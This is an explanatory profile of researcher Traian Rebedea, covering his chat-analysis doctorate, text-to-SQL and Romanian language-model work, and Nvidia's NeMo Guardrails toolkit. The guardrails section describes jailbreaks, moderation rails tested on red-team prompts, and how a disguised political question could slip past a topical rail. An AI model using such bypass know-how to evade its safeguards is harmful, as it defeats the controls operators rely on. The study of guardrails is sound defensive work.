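# Traian Rebedea: from language research in Bucharest to AI safety research at Nvidia

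## Who is Traian Rebedea, and what did their doctoral research show?

Traian Rebedea is a computer scientist who works on programs that process human language and, in recent years, on ways to keep AI chatbots within set limits. According to RoNLP, a group of language researchers at the National University of Science and Technology Politehnica Bucharest, Rebedea holds two posts: associate professor at the university and Principal Applied Data Scientist at the chip maker Nvidia.

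Four terms describe most of this work. Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds programs to analyse or produce human language. A large language model (LLM), the basis of current chatbots, is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to continue a text. A dialogue system is a program that converses with people, often to complete a task such as a booking. A guardrail, or rail, limits or steers an LLM application's inputs, outputs or actions. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping a model away from harmful topics.

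Rebedea was publishing on student chats by 2008 and was a teaching assistant at Politehnica in 2010 (Trăușan-Matu and Rebedea, 2010). They defended their doctorate on 14 December 2012, according to their defence slides, although a team page of the Institute of Mathematics of the Romanian Academy & University Politehnica of Bucharest gives the year as 2013. They then worked on projects with companies, on topics including opinion mining and people search. Rebedea later co-founded the start-up RoboSelf and worked there on Colang, a language for describing conversation flows. The NeMo Guardrails paper, with Rebedea as first author, appeared in 2023, followed by *Guardrails and Security for LLMs*, a conference tutorial by Rebedea, Derczynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2025).

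Rebedea's doctoral research dealt with conversations between people, rather than with chatbots, and with what software can work out from the transcripts.

### The adviser and the early papers

Rebedea's doctoral adviser was Ștefan Trăușan-Matu, who did AI research at a state informatics institute in Bucharest from 1985 and moved to Politehnica in 1994. Trăușan-Matu spent time at Drexel University in Philadelphia on a Fulbright in 2005, and that year wrote a first paper comparing chats with polyphonic music with the learning researchers Gerry Stahl and Zemel. The Romanian Academy later gave Trăușan-Matu an award for the model that grew out of the comparison, according to the profile *Stefan Trausan-Matu* from Precis, a research centre at Politehnica.

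Rebedea joined this line of work early. Rebedea, Trausan-Matu and Chiru (2008), in *Extraction of Socio-semantic Data from Chat Conversations in Collaborative Learning Communities*, started from the problem that language-understanding software was not good enough to analyse online discussions automatically. Trausan-Matu and Rebedea (2009), in *Polyphonic Inter-Animation of Voices in VMT*, proposed tools to find and draw the connections between chat messages. VMT stands for Virtual Math Teams, a project in which small groups of learners solved mathematics problems by chat.

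### Several conversations in one chat

Computer-supported collaborative learning (CSCL) is learning in groups through software such as chats and forums, and also the research field that studies it. The researchers at Politehnica had a practical reason to study it, because they taught this way themselves. In a typical assignment, four students chatted without a moderator, each playing the director of a company that sold one technology (chat, forum, blog or wiki). They first argued for their own product against the others, then discussed how to combine all four. According to *PolyCAFe* by Trausan-Matu, Dascalu and Rebedea (2014), a chat usually lasted around two hours, and a tutor needed at least that long, sometimes twice as long, to assess it.

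Much of that time goes into working out who is answering whom, because everyone in a chat can type at once. In a face-to-face discussion, people normally speak one at a time, and a reply follows the remark it answers.

The 2014 paper prints fourteen consecutive messages from one such debate, numbered 76 to 89. In message 76 Florin asks why blogs are friendly to search engines. In 77 Bogdan defends chats in answer to message 72. Elena replies to Florin in 78 that one can use keywords, Florin asks for more detail in 80, Elena gives it in 84, and Florin says thanks in 87. Meanwhile, Raluca and Bogdan argue in 81 and 83 about how hard a chat application is to program. Only the last of the fourteen messages, 89, refers to the one immediately above it, so a program that assumed each message answers the previous one would be wrong about nearly all of them.

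The students' chat software let them link a message to an earlier one, and they did so in thirteen of the fourteen messages. These are explicit links. Message 85, in which Elena calls a blog the best way to promote a site, has no such link. A human reader sees at once that it continues from message 84, which is also about blogs, but software has to infer this from clues such as the repeated word. Connections that the writer did not mark are implicit links, and finding them was the central technical task.

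### What the group took from Bakhtin

The theory behind the work comes from Mikhail Bakhtin, a Russian literary theorist who described Dostoevsky's novels as polyphonic, meaning that many independent voices sound together without merging. Bakhtin also held that every utterance carries echoes of earlier ones. Other researchers had already recommended these ideas for CSCL, but Trăușan-Matu and Rebedea observed in 2010 that hardly anyone had tried to apply them.

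A voice in this sense is a position, such as a proposal or an objection, that later messages return to. Two students can express the same voice, and one student can express several. Voices clash or agree, much like the lines of a Bach fugue, and the group called this interaction inter-animation. The blog-and-wiki assignment follows the same plan, with conflict in the first half and a joint solution in the second.

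The useful part for software is the rule that a message counts for more if others build on it. The rest was harder to program. In *Automatic Feedback System for Collaborative Learning Using Chats and Forums*, Rebedea, Trausan-Matu and Chiru (2010) settled for a first approximation in which any repeated noun, verb, adjective or adverb becomes a voice, and the number of repetitions helps to set its strength. This is much cruder than Bakhtin's idea of a voice, since two students who both keep writing "wiki" may hold opposite positions. They explained that chains of argument are very difficult to detect automatically, while repeated words are easy.

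### How PolyCAFe works

This work produced PolyCAFe (Polyphonic Conversation Analysis and Feedback Generation), a system that processes chat or forum logs in stages. The group built it within Language Technologies for Lifelong Learning, a European Union project whose Romanian part Trăușan-Matu directed, according to University Politehnica of Bucharest's profile *Stefan TRAUSAN-MATU*.

The program treats each message as one unit. To clean the text, it corrects spelling, expands chat abbreviations, drops words such as "the" and "to", and reduces the remaining words to their stems, so that "blogs" and "blog" match.

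The program takes explicit links straight from the log. To find implicit links, it looks for repeated words and for pairs of messages that belong together by type, such as a question and its answer or two greetings. It also tries to work out what words like "it" refer to, and measures similarity of meaning using WordNet, a database of word relations, and latent semantic analysis. Latent semantic analysis uses a large collection of texts on the subject to give each word a position in a mathematical space, where words from similar contexts lie close together. The similarity of two messages is the cosine of the angle between their positions, which is close to 1 for messages on the same subject and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The program compares messages only within a window of at most 20.

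In the graph, each message is a node and each link is a line between two nodes, weighted by similarity. Chains of linked messages are the discussion threads.

**Scoring messages.** A message's score has three components. One is the length of its meaningful words. Another is its number of incoming and outgoing links. The most important is semantic, and it combines four measures:

- thread cohesion: the share of a message's links to earlier messages whose similarity exceeds a threshold;
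- future impact: the sum of the similarities between the message and the later messages linked to it, again counting only those above the threshold;
- relevance: the similarity between the message and the whole conversation;
- topic coverage: its similarity to the keywords that the tutor set.

Future impact is the part of the program closest to Bakhtin's echo. Elena's message 84, for example, drew two replies. Raluca's reply claims the same advantage for forums, so it would probably add to the message's score. Florin's reply, "ok, thanks for the info", probably wouldn't, because it has almost no subject matter to compare.

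The program also estimates how much the group worked together, using a measure called gain. For each earlier message that the current one links to, it adds that message's score to its gain and multiplies the sum by the similarity between the two messages. Credit therefore passes down a thread and shrinks as the topic changes. Gain is personal if the earlier message came from the same student and collaborative if it came from someone else. The estimate is the collaborative share of total gain. To measure each student's involvement, the program uses a second graph with students as nodes.

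Tutors and students get feedback that includes a list of the main concepts, a score for each message, and a diagram with one row per participant and coloured lines for the links. They also get verbal grades such as "GOOD". The group derived the thresholds for these grades from about 100 earlier conversations.

PolyCAFe displays signal words such as "but" and "same" and leaves the reader to judge whether two voices agree or clash, a part of the theory it does not automate. Trausan-Matu and colleagues call the system a starting point that covers only some of the first steps of their method.

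### Did it help tutors and students?

The group first tried PolyCAFe in 2009–2010 with nine students and five tutors. The tutors were enthusiastic, but only 63 per cent of the students thought the feedback improved their learning. Dissatisfied students mainly complained that some indicators looked inaccurate.

A larger trial followed in 2010–2011, with six tutors and 35 final-year students in seven teams of five. Each team held two chats. After the first, five teams received feedback from both PolyCAFe and tutors, while the other two received feedback only from tutors.

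The clearest result was that PolyCAFe saved tutors time. Four tutors assessed each of the seven first-round chats, two with the system and two without. Preparing feedback took 84 minutes on average without it and 55 minutes with it, a saving of 35 per cent. Rebedea and colleagues had reported in 2010 that an earlier version saved almost half the time in a previous test, so the gain was somewhat smaller under closer measurement. The standard deviation rose from 15 to 20 minutes, which the researchers attributed to some tutors using the software inefficiently. The small control group does not weaken the finding, because tutors assessed every chat both with and without the system. The timings do not show whether the feedback was as good, since a tutor who trusts the program's summary and skims the transcript will also finish sooner.

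For each chat, the tutors ranked the five participants by importance, and the students ranked one another. PolyCAFe's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the tutors' average ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.84 for the students' average ranking.

Averaging makes agreement look stronger in such comparisons because it smooths out individual disagreement. The paper notes that correlations between individual raters drop sharply, since with only five people to rank, a single swap changes a lot. It prints the full rankings for one chat, where the two tutors swapped first and second place and agreed on everything else, giving a rank correlation of 0.9. PolyCAFe's order was identical to the second tutor's, so on that chat, at least, the program differed from a tutor no more than the tutors differed from each other. The paper also calls the system "more objective", which does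 not follow, because a program that tracks the tutors' average also reproduces whatever the tutors wrongly reward.

The evidence that students learned to discuss better is much weaker. In the second round of chats, messages from the teams with PolyCAFe scored 6.8 per cent higher on average (6.80 against 6.37, according to Rebedea's defence slides), and those teams had 29 per cent more links per message. The other measures the group compared showed no noticeable increase.

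The ten control students produced only two conversations, and messages within one conversation depend on each other, so the comparison is really five chats against two. There are 21 ways to pick two chats out of seven. Even if both control chats had scored below all the others, which is the strongest result this design could have given, that would happen by chance about one time in 21, or just under 5 per cent. One quiet team could account for the whole difference. Researchers can use a control group this small to judge whether an effect is worth testing on more teams and roughly how large it might be, but not to establish that the feedback caused it.

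PolyCAFe also did the scoring, a problem that more control teams would not have solved. Students who had seen the program reward linked, on-topic messages could write more of them without understanding the subject any better. Marks from tutors who did not know which teams were the controls would have been a fairer test, but the tutors gave no manual feedback for the second round.

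## What has Rebedea taught and researched at Politehnica since the doctorate?

After the doctorate Rebedea stayed at Politehnica. According to RoNLP, Rebedea is an associate professor there and teaches algorithm design, machine learning and information retrieval, the field on which search engines are based. In 2016 they co-wrote a textbook with Trăușan-Matu and Mihai Dascălu, a colleague from the PolyCAFe work. The department's profile, *Traian Eugen Rebedea*, lists the book as *Proiectarea algoritmilor. O abordare practică* ("Algorithm Design: A Practical Approach").

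Rebedea has led three research grants worth more than $1.5 million in total and coordinates a group of more than ten people working on machine learning and NLP. Outside the university, Rebedea co-organises Romanian AI Days and the Bucharest Deep Learning meet-up.

The group's papers cover many subjects. Pirtoaca, Rebedea and Ruseti (2019) built a system that looked up Wikipedia texts to answer multiple-choice questions, and it took first place on two popular leaderboards. The same year, Bodîrlău, Budulan and Rebedea showed that a booking chatbot learned faster, in some cases ten times faster, if it had first trained on a different kind of task. But the group worked for years on two subjects: database queries in plain language, and language models for Romanian.

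### From a question to a database query

Most organisations keep their records in databases made of tables. Getting an answer from them requires a query in a language such as SQL, which most employees don't know. Researchers have tried since the 1970s to let people ask in ordinary words instead, mostly with hand-written grammars and rules. Rebedea's project Text2NeuralQL, which ran from 2016 to 2018, used neural networks for this task.

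The idea was to treat the task as translation from English to SQL. A translation network learns from pairs of sentences, but the existing test collections that paired questions with SQL had fewer than 200 pairs each. Brad, Iacob and colleagues (2017), in *Dataset for a Neural Natural Language Interface for Databases (NNLIDB)*, found a much larger supply at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Anyone can query its database through a public page, and users must give each query a title. The researchers started with about two million queries and removed duplicates, descriptions that contained SQL, and all but one query for each repeated description, which left 24,890 pairs.

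Many titles describe their queries badly, so for testing, two students wrote 780 new descriptions of 296 queries and ran each query to check that the results matched.

One of the paper's examples starts from the request "top 50 users from india". The network reads the request and writes a query one word at a time, looking back at the relevant words of the request as it goes. The result has four parts:

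- `select top 50`, followed by five columns to display, including each user's name and location;
- `from users`, which picks the table;
- `where location like india`, which filters the rows;
- `order by reputation desc`, which puts the users with the highest reputation first.

The request doesn't define a "top" user. The network ranked users by reputation, presumably because many of its training queries do. The filter is weaker because, as printed, it lacks the quotation marks that SQL needs around text. Even with them, it would find only people who had entered exactly "India", and would miss someone who had entered "Mumbai, India".

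Small errors were the main problem. For example, when asked for the text of the highest-scored comment, the network wrote a sensible-looking query for the top hundred comments. On the students' descriptions, 82 per cent of the tables it named were correct, but only 55 per cent of the columns. Brad and colleagues acknowledged that most queries returned the wrong result when run. These figures are now outdated, but the reason for the failures shaped the later research.

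The network never received the schema, which is the list of a database's tables and columns. It had learned names such as `users` and `reputation` from the training queries. Suppose a hospital wants a list of its patients from India, and its database has a table called `patients` with a column `country_code`, in which India appears as `IN`. The network's input wouldn't include this information, so it would probably use `users` and `location` again. Retraining it on the hospital's own queries might help, but few hospitals have thousands of queries with descriptions attached.

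Hosu, Iacob and colleagues (2018) split the task in two. A first network generates a sketch of the query with placeholders for the names, roughly "select the top 50 from some table where some column matches a value". A second network takes the request and the sketch as input and fills in the names. The model did better than earlier ones on the Stack Exchange data and on another large dataset, WikiSQL. The split makes sense because the form of a query can be reused across databases, while the names usually can't.

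By 2020 the field had moved towards giving networks the schema. Iacob, Brad and colleagues (2020) identified three main directions in a survey. Schema linking matches words in the question to tables and columns, such as "from India" to `country_code`. Schema encoding lets the network use the schema when processing the question. Grammar-based decoders build the query according to the rules of SQL, which prevents malformed queries but doesn't help find the right column. The department's profile also lists a 2025 patent, *Systems and methods for translating natural language sentences into database queries*.

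### The first Romanian models

The group's earlier Romanian models were versions of BERT, a type of neural network that reads and classifies text but doesn't hold conversations. Masala, Iacob and colleagues (2021) trained one, jurBERT, on a large collection of legal texts so that it could predict court rulings. It outperformed several strong alternatives on two sets of Romanian cases involving banks. But court documents are long, and these models can read only a limited amount at once. Masala, Rebedea and Velicu (2024) tested ways to extend that limit on four sets of cases, and found that training on legal texts and handling long texts were both critical.

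Another project made the models smaller and faster through distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Avram, Catrina and colleagues (2022) distilled two Romanian BERT models separately, then trained a third student on both teachers. The students were about 35 per cent smaller and twice as fast as their teachers, with comparable performance on five language tasks.

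### OpenLLM-Ro and its recipe

The work moved to LLMs in 2024. Rebedea co-leads OpenLLM-Ro, an initiative of Politehnica, the University of Bucharest and the Institute for Logic and Data Science that builds open models for Romanian, with the bank BRD Groupe Société Générale as its main partner. The university researchers worked unpaid and Politehnica provided the computing power, according to the first technical report, *OpenLLM-Ro* by Masala, Ilie-Ablachim and colleagues (2024).

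According to the launch statement, available in English from the Maltese digital authority MDIA, many companies restrict outside chatbots to protect confidential data and so need a model that runs on their own computers, but the open models available for this had been trained on little Romanian text. Rebedea said in the statement that good Romanian models would need large, well-curated text collections and more graphics processors, and he asked public and private bodies for support.

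The team described its full training method in a second paper, *Vorbești Românește?* (2024), whose title means "Do you speak Romanian?". They started with an open model trained mainly on English, at first Meta's Llama 2, and continued its training on Romanian web pages from CulturaX, a multilingual collection with about 40 million Romanian documents. They used up to 20 per cent of those documents. The average score on six academic tests fell from 39.2 with 5 per cent of the documents to 38.0 with 20 per cent, and the researchers suspected that low-quality pages were the cause. They still kept the 20 per cent version, because models trained on more Romanian gained more from the next step.

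In that step the model learned to follow instructions by training on about 2.7 million examples. Good Romanian examples were scarce, so the team machine-translated most of the set from English. People had written only about 25,000 of the originals. For newer starting models (Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma), the team skipped the web pages and trained on the instructions alone.

The team used machine translations of the six academic tests but hand-translated MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that another LLM marks. Romanian humanities scholars wrote a further test, RoCulturaBench, with 100 prompts on subjects from grammar and history to cooking and national stereotypes.

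On the academic tests, every Romanian version beat the original chat model. The gain was large for Llama 2 (from 36.8 to 44.5) and small for Llama 3 (from 50.6 to 52.2). Results on the other two tests were more mixed. In the table, the original models have an extra instruction to answer in Romanian, and "preferences" means further training on 15,000 translated examples showing which answers people prefer.

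| Starting model | MT-Bench: original | Romanian version | With preferences | RoCulturaBench: original | Romanian version | With preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1.08 | 4.43 | 4.61 | 1.21 | 4.08 | 4.80 |
| Mistral | 5.03 | 5.29 | 5.88 | 3.68 | 3.99 | 4.72 |
| Llama 3 | 5.96 | 5.38 | 5.87 | 4.62 | 3.81 | 4.40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.69 | 5.42 | 6.21 | 3.54 | 3.55 | 4.42 |
| Gemma | 4.83 | 5.24 | 5.48 | 3.38 | 3.51 | 3.94 |

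Llama 2 scored very low mostly because it often replied in English, even when told not to. The team gave every such answer a zero because the LLM that did the marking did not penalise them when asked. Llama 3 could already answer in Romanian, and the original model beat the Romanian version on both tests, even after the preference training. The paper's claim of state-of-the-art results "across the board" is therefore too strong. Some abilities also got worse. When the models answered questions about a passage after seeing at most a few examples, the original Llama 3.1 scored 64 and its Romanian version 24.

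Masala and colleagues argue that a model gets its cultural knowledge mainly from training on large amounts of text, and that translated instructions add little. Llama 2's results partly support this. It was the only model the team trained on Romanian web pages, and its final version had the best culture score in the table even though it was the oldest starting model. But Mistral came within 0.08 points of that score without those pages, so the evidence is weak.

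According to the paper, the models also have no safeguards and could produce toxic, dangerous or illegal content. Anyone who builds a public chatbot on them has to add safeguards separately.

Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) returned to the quality of the web pages in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*. They had an LLM label Romanian texts by educational value, topic and format, then trained a small model to do the same labelling with less computing power. Models trained on the filtered texts did better on several tests.

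### Models that read Romanian images

Rebedea and three colleagues extended the method to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. For *Înțelegi românește?* ("Do you understand Romanian?") (Masala, Leordeanu and colleagues, 2026), they assembled about 3.1 million training examples, most of them from English collections. This time they also translated the text inside the pictures. Software found the English text in an image, translated it and put the Romanian version in the same place, in a similar font and size. For charts that came with their source code, the team translated the labels in the code and redrew the charts.

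Translating the images added a little under two points on average. Starting from a Romanian LLM instead of the ordinary Llama 3 made almost no difference. Training the model to read text from images mattered more, and without it, its scores fell in every test category.

All five models the team adapted scored higher on average across 19 tests. The smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, with 2 billion parameters, rose from 51.3 to 62.7, above the unadapted 4-billion-parameter version (61.4) and level with the unadapted 8-billion-parameter version. Part of the gain may come from overlap, since six of the 19 tests draw on the same collections as the training data.

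HoraVQA, which the team made for this paper, doesn't have that problem. Seven volunteers wrote its 580 questions in Romanian about 232 pictures of Romanian life. One asks for the meaning of *Revolutionary Romania*, a painting in which a portrait of Maria Rosetti stands for the hopes of the 1848 revolutionaries. Every adapted model again beat its original, but larger unadapted models stayed ahead. The adapted Qwen3-VL scored 54.0, against 59.0 for the original with 4 billion parameters. This contradicts the abstract's claim that the adapted models surpass the next size up "across all evaluated benchmarks". The likely reason is the one the group gave in 2024, that a model can learn Romanian from translated material without learning much about Romania.

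OpenLLM-Ro released these models in June 2026, together with the training and test data. They have no dedicated safety mechanisms, a limitation the first paper also warned about two years earlier.

### Sorting text with few labelled examples

Rebedea did much of this work while also employed at Nvidia. *MultiMatch*, by Sirbu, Popovici and colleagues (2025), lists Rebedea under both institutions, and Trăușan-Matu, Rebedea's former doctoral adviser, is a co-author. The acknowledgements list funding from a Romanian AI programme and two American awards, but none from Nvidia.

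The paper is about text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Labelling thousands of reviews by hand is expensive. In semi-supervised learning, a model starts from a few labelled texts, predicts labels for many unlabelled ones and trains on those predictions, at the risk of training on wrong labels.

MultiMatch guards against this with three classifiers that share one underlying network. Two of them propose the label from which the third learns, and they take turns in these roles. What happens next depends on how confident the two are, judged partly by how clearly each has favoured its label over the course of training:

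- if both are confident and agree, the third learns from the label as normal;
- if only one is confident, its label counts for more, because the text is probably difficult and so more instructive;
- if neither is confident, or both are but they disagree, the method skips the text for the time being.

With only 20 labelled film reviews, MultiMatch recovered most of the accuracy that the full set of labels would have added. It misclassified 6.9 per cent of the test reviews, compared with 20.3 per cent for a model trained on those 20 alone and 5.7 per cent for one trained on the full labelled set.

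MultiMatch's lead over rival methods was much smaller. It had the lowest error in 8 of 10 set-ups, but its average error was only 0.28 percentage points lower than the runner-up, MarginMatch. Its lead widened when some categories were far rarer than others, as they often are in practice. In those tests, MultiMatch's error rate averaged 44.2 per cent, compared with 47.4 per cent for the next best method.

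## How did Rebedea come to Nvidia, and how does NeMo Guardrails work?

At Nvidia, Rebedea helped build NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that lets developers add safeguards to a model from outside. It works even with models that have no safeguards of their own, such as those from OpenLLM-Ro. Some of its ideas, and at least one of the people who worked on it, came from start-ups in Bucharest.

### From people search to RoboSelf

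From 2014 to 2018 Rebedea worked as an NLP researcher at PeopleIndex in Bucharest, part of the British company 3Desk, according to his *Curriculum vitae* (2021). The business, also called Wholi, was building a search engine for finding people. Its founder, Razvan Dinu, had studied computer science at Politehnica and held a doctorate in AI from Montpellier, according to the directory profile *Razvan Dinu*. Open Data Incubator's *3Desk* page lists Dinu and Rebedea in the same team of eleven. The two later became equal first authors of the NeMo Guardrails paper.

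Rebedea also co-founded RoboSelf and was its chief data scientist. The start-up sold software robots that handled office tasks such as invoices, tax reports, timesheets and customer interaction, according to the directory entry *Roboself*. His role, according to RoNLP, was to build Colang and use deep learning to improve the software's understanding of language.

No public source says when or how Rebedea joined Nvidia. Rebedea's November 2021 CV lists company jobs up to 2020 but neither RoboSelf nor Nvidia. This is weak evidence about the timing, because the CV may be out of date; its list of publications stops in 2018. By 2023 both Rebedea and Dinu listed Nvidia as their employer. It is unclear whether Dinu had also been at RoboSelf, and whether Nvidia hired the two separately or took over the start-up's work.

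Accounts of Colang's origin differ too. RoNLP says the work was done at RoboSelf, while Nvidia's technical launch post describes Colang as "developed by NVIDIA". Both could be right if Nvidia continued what the start-up had begun. In *Right on Track*, Nvidia's launch announcement, Cohen called the toolkit "the product of several years' research" but didn't say where that research took place.

### Why the toolkit needed its own language

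Older dialogue systems divided the work between two components. One sorted each message into a fixed set of intents, such as "check my balance". The other, the dialogue manager, chose the next step and the reply from another fixed set. Rasa, an open-source tool that Rebedea's CV lists among their skills, works this way. Such systems follow their scripts, but someone has to foresee every intent and write every path.

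Chatbots built on LLMs, by contrast, can respond to almost anything, including subjects a company would rather avoid. They also drift off topic, make up facts and are vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are messages written to get around a model's limits.

Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) combined the two approaches in *NeMo Guardrails*. Their software sits between the user and the LLM. A developer writes rules in Colang, a mixture of plain English and Python, and a program called the runtime applies them during the conversation. According to Nvidia's *Colang Guide*, existing methods such as flow charts were poorly suited to conversations as flexible as those with an LLM.

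The paper calls these rules programmable rails. A developer can add one in a few lines and read it to see what it does. Embedded rails are limits that a model learns in training. They usually require many responses that people have rated, and developers who use the finished model can't easily change them.

Nvidia released the toolkit in April 2023, and the paper followed in October.

### How a bot declines a political question

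One of the paper's sample bots answers questions about the monthly US employment report. Suppose its developer doesn't want it to discuss politics. The developer writes:

- a canonical form, `ask about politics`, with a few sample messages such as "Which party is better for the economy?";
- a flow in which `user ask about politics` leads to `bot inform cannot answer`;
- if they like, the exact wording of the refusal.

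A canonical form is a short standard phrase for the meaning shared by many differently worded messages. A user types, "Who should I vote for in November?"

**Finding the canonical form.** The toolkit has already converted every sample message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, much as PolyCAFe did with student chats. It converts the new message too and finds the five nearest samples. It puts these in a prompt with general instructions, a sample conversation and the conversation so far. The LLM then writes a canonical form for the new message, in this case `ask about politics`. For this step, the toolkit sets the LLM's temperature, which controls how much its output varies, to zero.

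The LLM might write a phrase that isn't on the developer's list, such as `ask about voting`, which appears in no rule. Developers can therefore let the runtime accept a phrase that is close enough in meaning to one on the list.

**Choosing the next step.** The dialogue manager finds the flow for `ask about politics` and takes the next step from it, `bot inform cannot answer`, without using the LLM. The LLM chooses the next step only when no flow fits, by imitating similar flows. In the paper's example, a travel bot has a flow for booking bus tickets, and the LLM generates a similar one for a user who wants a flight.

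**Producing the reply.** The LLM writes a message that carries out the chosen step, using a higher temperature so that the wording varies. It might write that it can't discuss politics but can help with the unemployment figures. If the developer has supplied a fixed refusal, the bot uses that instead.

So the only firm rule is in the middle step, and it applies only if the LLM has labelled the message correctly. "Do the latest job figures show that the president has failed?" is harder to label. It closely resembles the questions the bot is meant to answer, and the nearest samples may all belong to `ask about headline numbers`. If the LLM chose that label, the rule about politics would not apply.

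### Checks on facts and safety

The rule about politics is a topical rail, meaning one that controls the subject or course of a conversation. The paper's other main category is execution rails, which run a developer's own code on what the user or the LLM has written. The toolkit came with several for safety, and each puts a yes-or-no question to an LLM:

- The fact-checking rail asks whether a source text, such as the employment report, supports the bot's answer. If it doesn't, the sample flow deletes the answer and tells the user that the bot doesn't know.
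- The hallucination rail is for questions without a source text. It collects several answers to the same question and asks whether the last one agrees with the others, since invented details tend to change from one attempt to the next. The sample flow keeps the answer but adds a warning.
- The input moderation rail, also called the jailbreak rail, asks whether a user's message would make a language model break its moderation policies.
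- The output moderation rail asks whether the bot's response is legal, ethical and harmless.

The question about voting isn't harmful, so it would probably pass both moderation rails, and only the topical rail would stop it. The hallucination rail misses a wrong answer if the LLM gives it every time, because the rail looks for inconsistency between answers.

### The results of 2023

Rebedea and colleagues tested the topical rails on two collections of user messages, one of small talk and one of questions to a bank. The bank test was harder, with 231 messages for 77 canonical forms, many of them close in meaning. The table gives the percentage of bank messages for which each model produced the right canonical form.

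| Model | Exact match only | Similar phrases also accepted |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 77 | 82 |
| llama2-13b-chat | 76 | not reported |
| falcon-7b-instruct | 70 | 76 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 38 | 73 |
| dolly-v2-3b | 32 | 62 |

OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo did badly on exact matches because it kept generating its own phrases. The small open models Falcon and Llama 2 came close to OpenAI's text-davinci-003. On small talk, text-davinci-003 reached 89 per cent.

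A model could sometimes choose the right next step even after getting the canonical form wrong. With exact matching, text-davinci-003 found the right form for 77 per cent of the bank messages but the right next step for 83 per cent. Even the best model took the wrong next step for about one bank message in six. The test measured whether the toolkit could sort ordinary questions. It provides little evidence about refusals, because nobody in it tried to lure the bot onto a forbidden subject.

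For the moderation rails, the researchers took 200 prompts from two datasets made by the AI company Anthropic. Half were the prompts that had worked best at drawing inappropriate responses from models, and half were genuine requests for help.

| Model and rails | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, no rails | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003, input rail | 87% | 3% |
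| text-davinci-003, both rails | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, no rails | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, both rails | about 99% | 2% |

The jump from 24 to 87 per cent is striking. Apparently text-davinci-003 was checking its own input, which would mean it could identify most harmful requests when prompted to check them but otherwise complied with them.

The paper calls the result for gpt-3.5-turbo "great", but that depends on how many of the messages a bot receives are harmful. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 are. At the rates in the table, the model alone would block 93 of them and no harmless ones. With both rails it would block 99 harmful messages and 198 harmless ones, so two-thirds of the blocked messages would be harmless. A bank might not accept that to block six more harmful messages. The 2 per cent rate for blocking harmless messages is also rough, because it comes from only 100 helpful prompts.

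The fact-checking test used questions and answers from MS MARCO, a public dataset. For half of the cases, text-davinci-003 rewrote the correct answer into a similar-looking one that the source text didn't support. Both OpenAI models judged about 80 per cent of the cases correctly, where guessing would give 50. The gpt-3.5-turbo model was better at catching unsupported answers, while text-davinci-003 was better at accepting supported ones.

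The hallucination test used only 20 questions, each with a false premise, such as when the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was established. Without the rail, text-davinci-003 accepted the false premise every time, and the rail caught 70 per cent of these cases. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the share caught rose from 65 per cent without the rail to 95 per cent with it. None of the questions had a right answer, so the test doesn't measure how often the rail would cast doubt on a correct answer.

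### Programmable and embedded rails together

Rebedea and colleagues recommend using programmable rails to supplement the rails embedded in a model through safety training, not to replace them. They write that their approach "is not a perfect solution" and advise developers not to rely on the toolkit alone where possible, especially for safety. They also recommend testing programmable rails thoroughly before putting an application into use. According to the paper, the sample applications show how to build rails and are not finished safety features.

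The moderation results support this advice, since the model with the strongest safety training, combined with both rails, gave the best protection. They also show that the two kinds of rail are not fully separate. The moderation rails work by putting questions to an LLM, and the paper specifies a "powerful, well-aligned" one. A developer can use the same Colang rules with a different model, but their accuracy depends on the model.

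The researchers are more confident about topical rails. Nobody can train a special model for every task and every forbidden subject, so they consider the toolkit a workable way to build a task-oriented bot without additional mechanisms.

### Criticism and costs

*Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) reviews NeMo Guardrails and two other open-source tools, Llama Guard and Guardrails AI. It concludes that the effectiveness of NeMo Guardrails is "closely tied to the performance of the KNN method". KNN (k-nearest neighbours) finds the stored samples closest to a new message.

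In principle the LLM can make up for a poor search, because it writes the canonical form itself and can ignore the samples. The 2023 tests suggest that it often doesn't. With all the available samples stored, text-davinci-003 matched 77 per cent of the bank messages exactly, compared with 65 per cent with three samples per canonical form and 50 per cent with one. Rebedea and colleagues recommend at least three samples per form. That helps with ordinary variation in wording, but a developer can't collect samples of every way someone might disguise a political question.

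Dong and colleagues also criticized all three tools more broadly for offering only basic infrastructure, such as a language for writing rules, without thorough research on how to build a satisfactory guardrail from it. They want developers to follow a process like that used for safety-critical software, from a precise specification through to verification, and ideally to prove that a guardrail withstands a defined range of attacks. The 2023 paper partly anticipates this, since it calls for testing and the toolkit includes evaluation tools. But the paper's evidence consists of average scores on test sets, which fall far short of guaranteeing that a guardrail will withstand such attacks.

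The researchers acknowledged that a reply took about three times as long and cost about three times as much with the toolkit as without it. Finding the canonical form, choosing the next step and writing the reply can take three LLM calls, and each has to wait for the one before. They argued that some developers would pay for more control, that computing would get cheaper and that small models already did well on topical rails. They were also looking into doing all three steps in a single call.

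Nvidia introduced that option in *Release v0.6.0*, along with a mode called `embeddings_only`. As its name suggests, this mode relies on comparing vectors, so it presumably saves time by relying more on the search that Dong and colleagues consider the weak point. According to Nvidia's *Release Notes* for version 0.18.0, the toolkit can also save time by storing and reusing the responses of the models that do the checking.

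### The toolkit in late 2026

Nvidia still develops NeMo Guardrails as open-source software. The project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, as Nvidia had it in May 2026, divides rails into five types:

- input rails, which check or change the user's message;
- dialog rails, which do the work of the original topical rails;
- retrieval rails, which check passages that the application has looked up for the LLM;
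- execution rails, which now cover only what goes into and comes out of external tools;
- output rails, which check or change the response.

Colang has a second version, but the first remains the default. Nvidia still warns that the built-in rails may not suit a given application.

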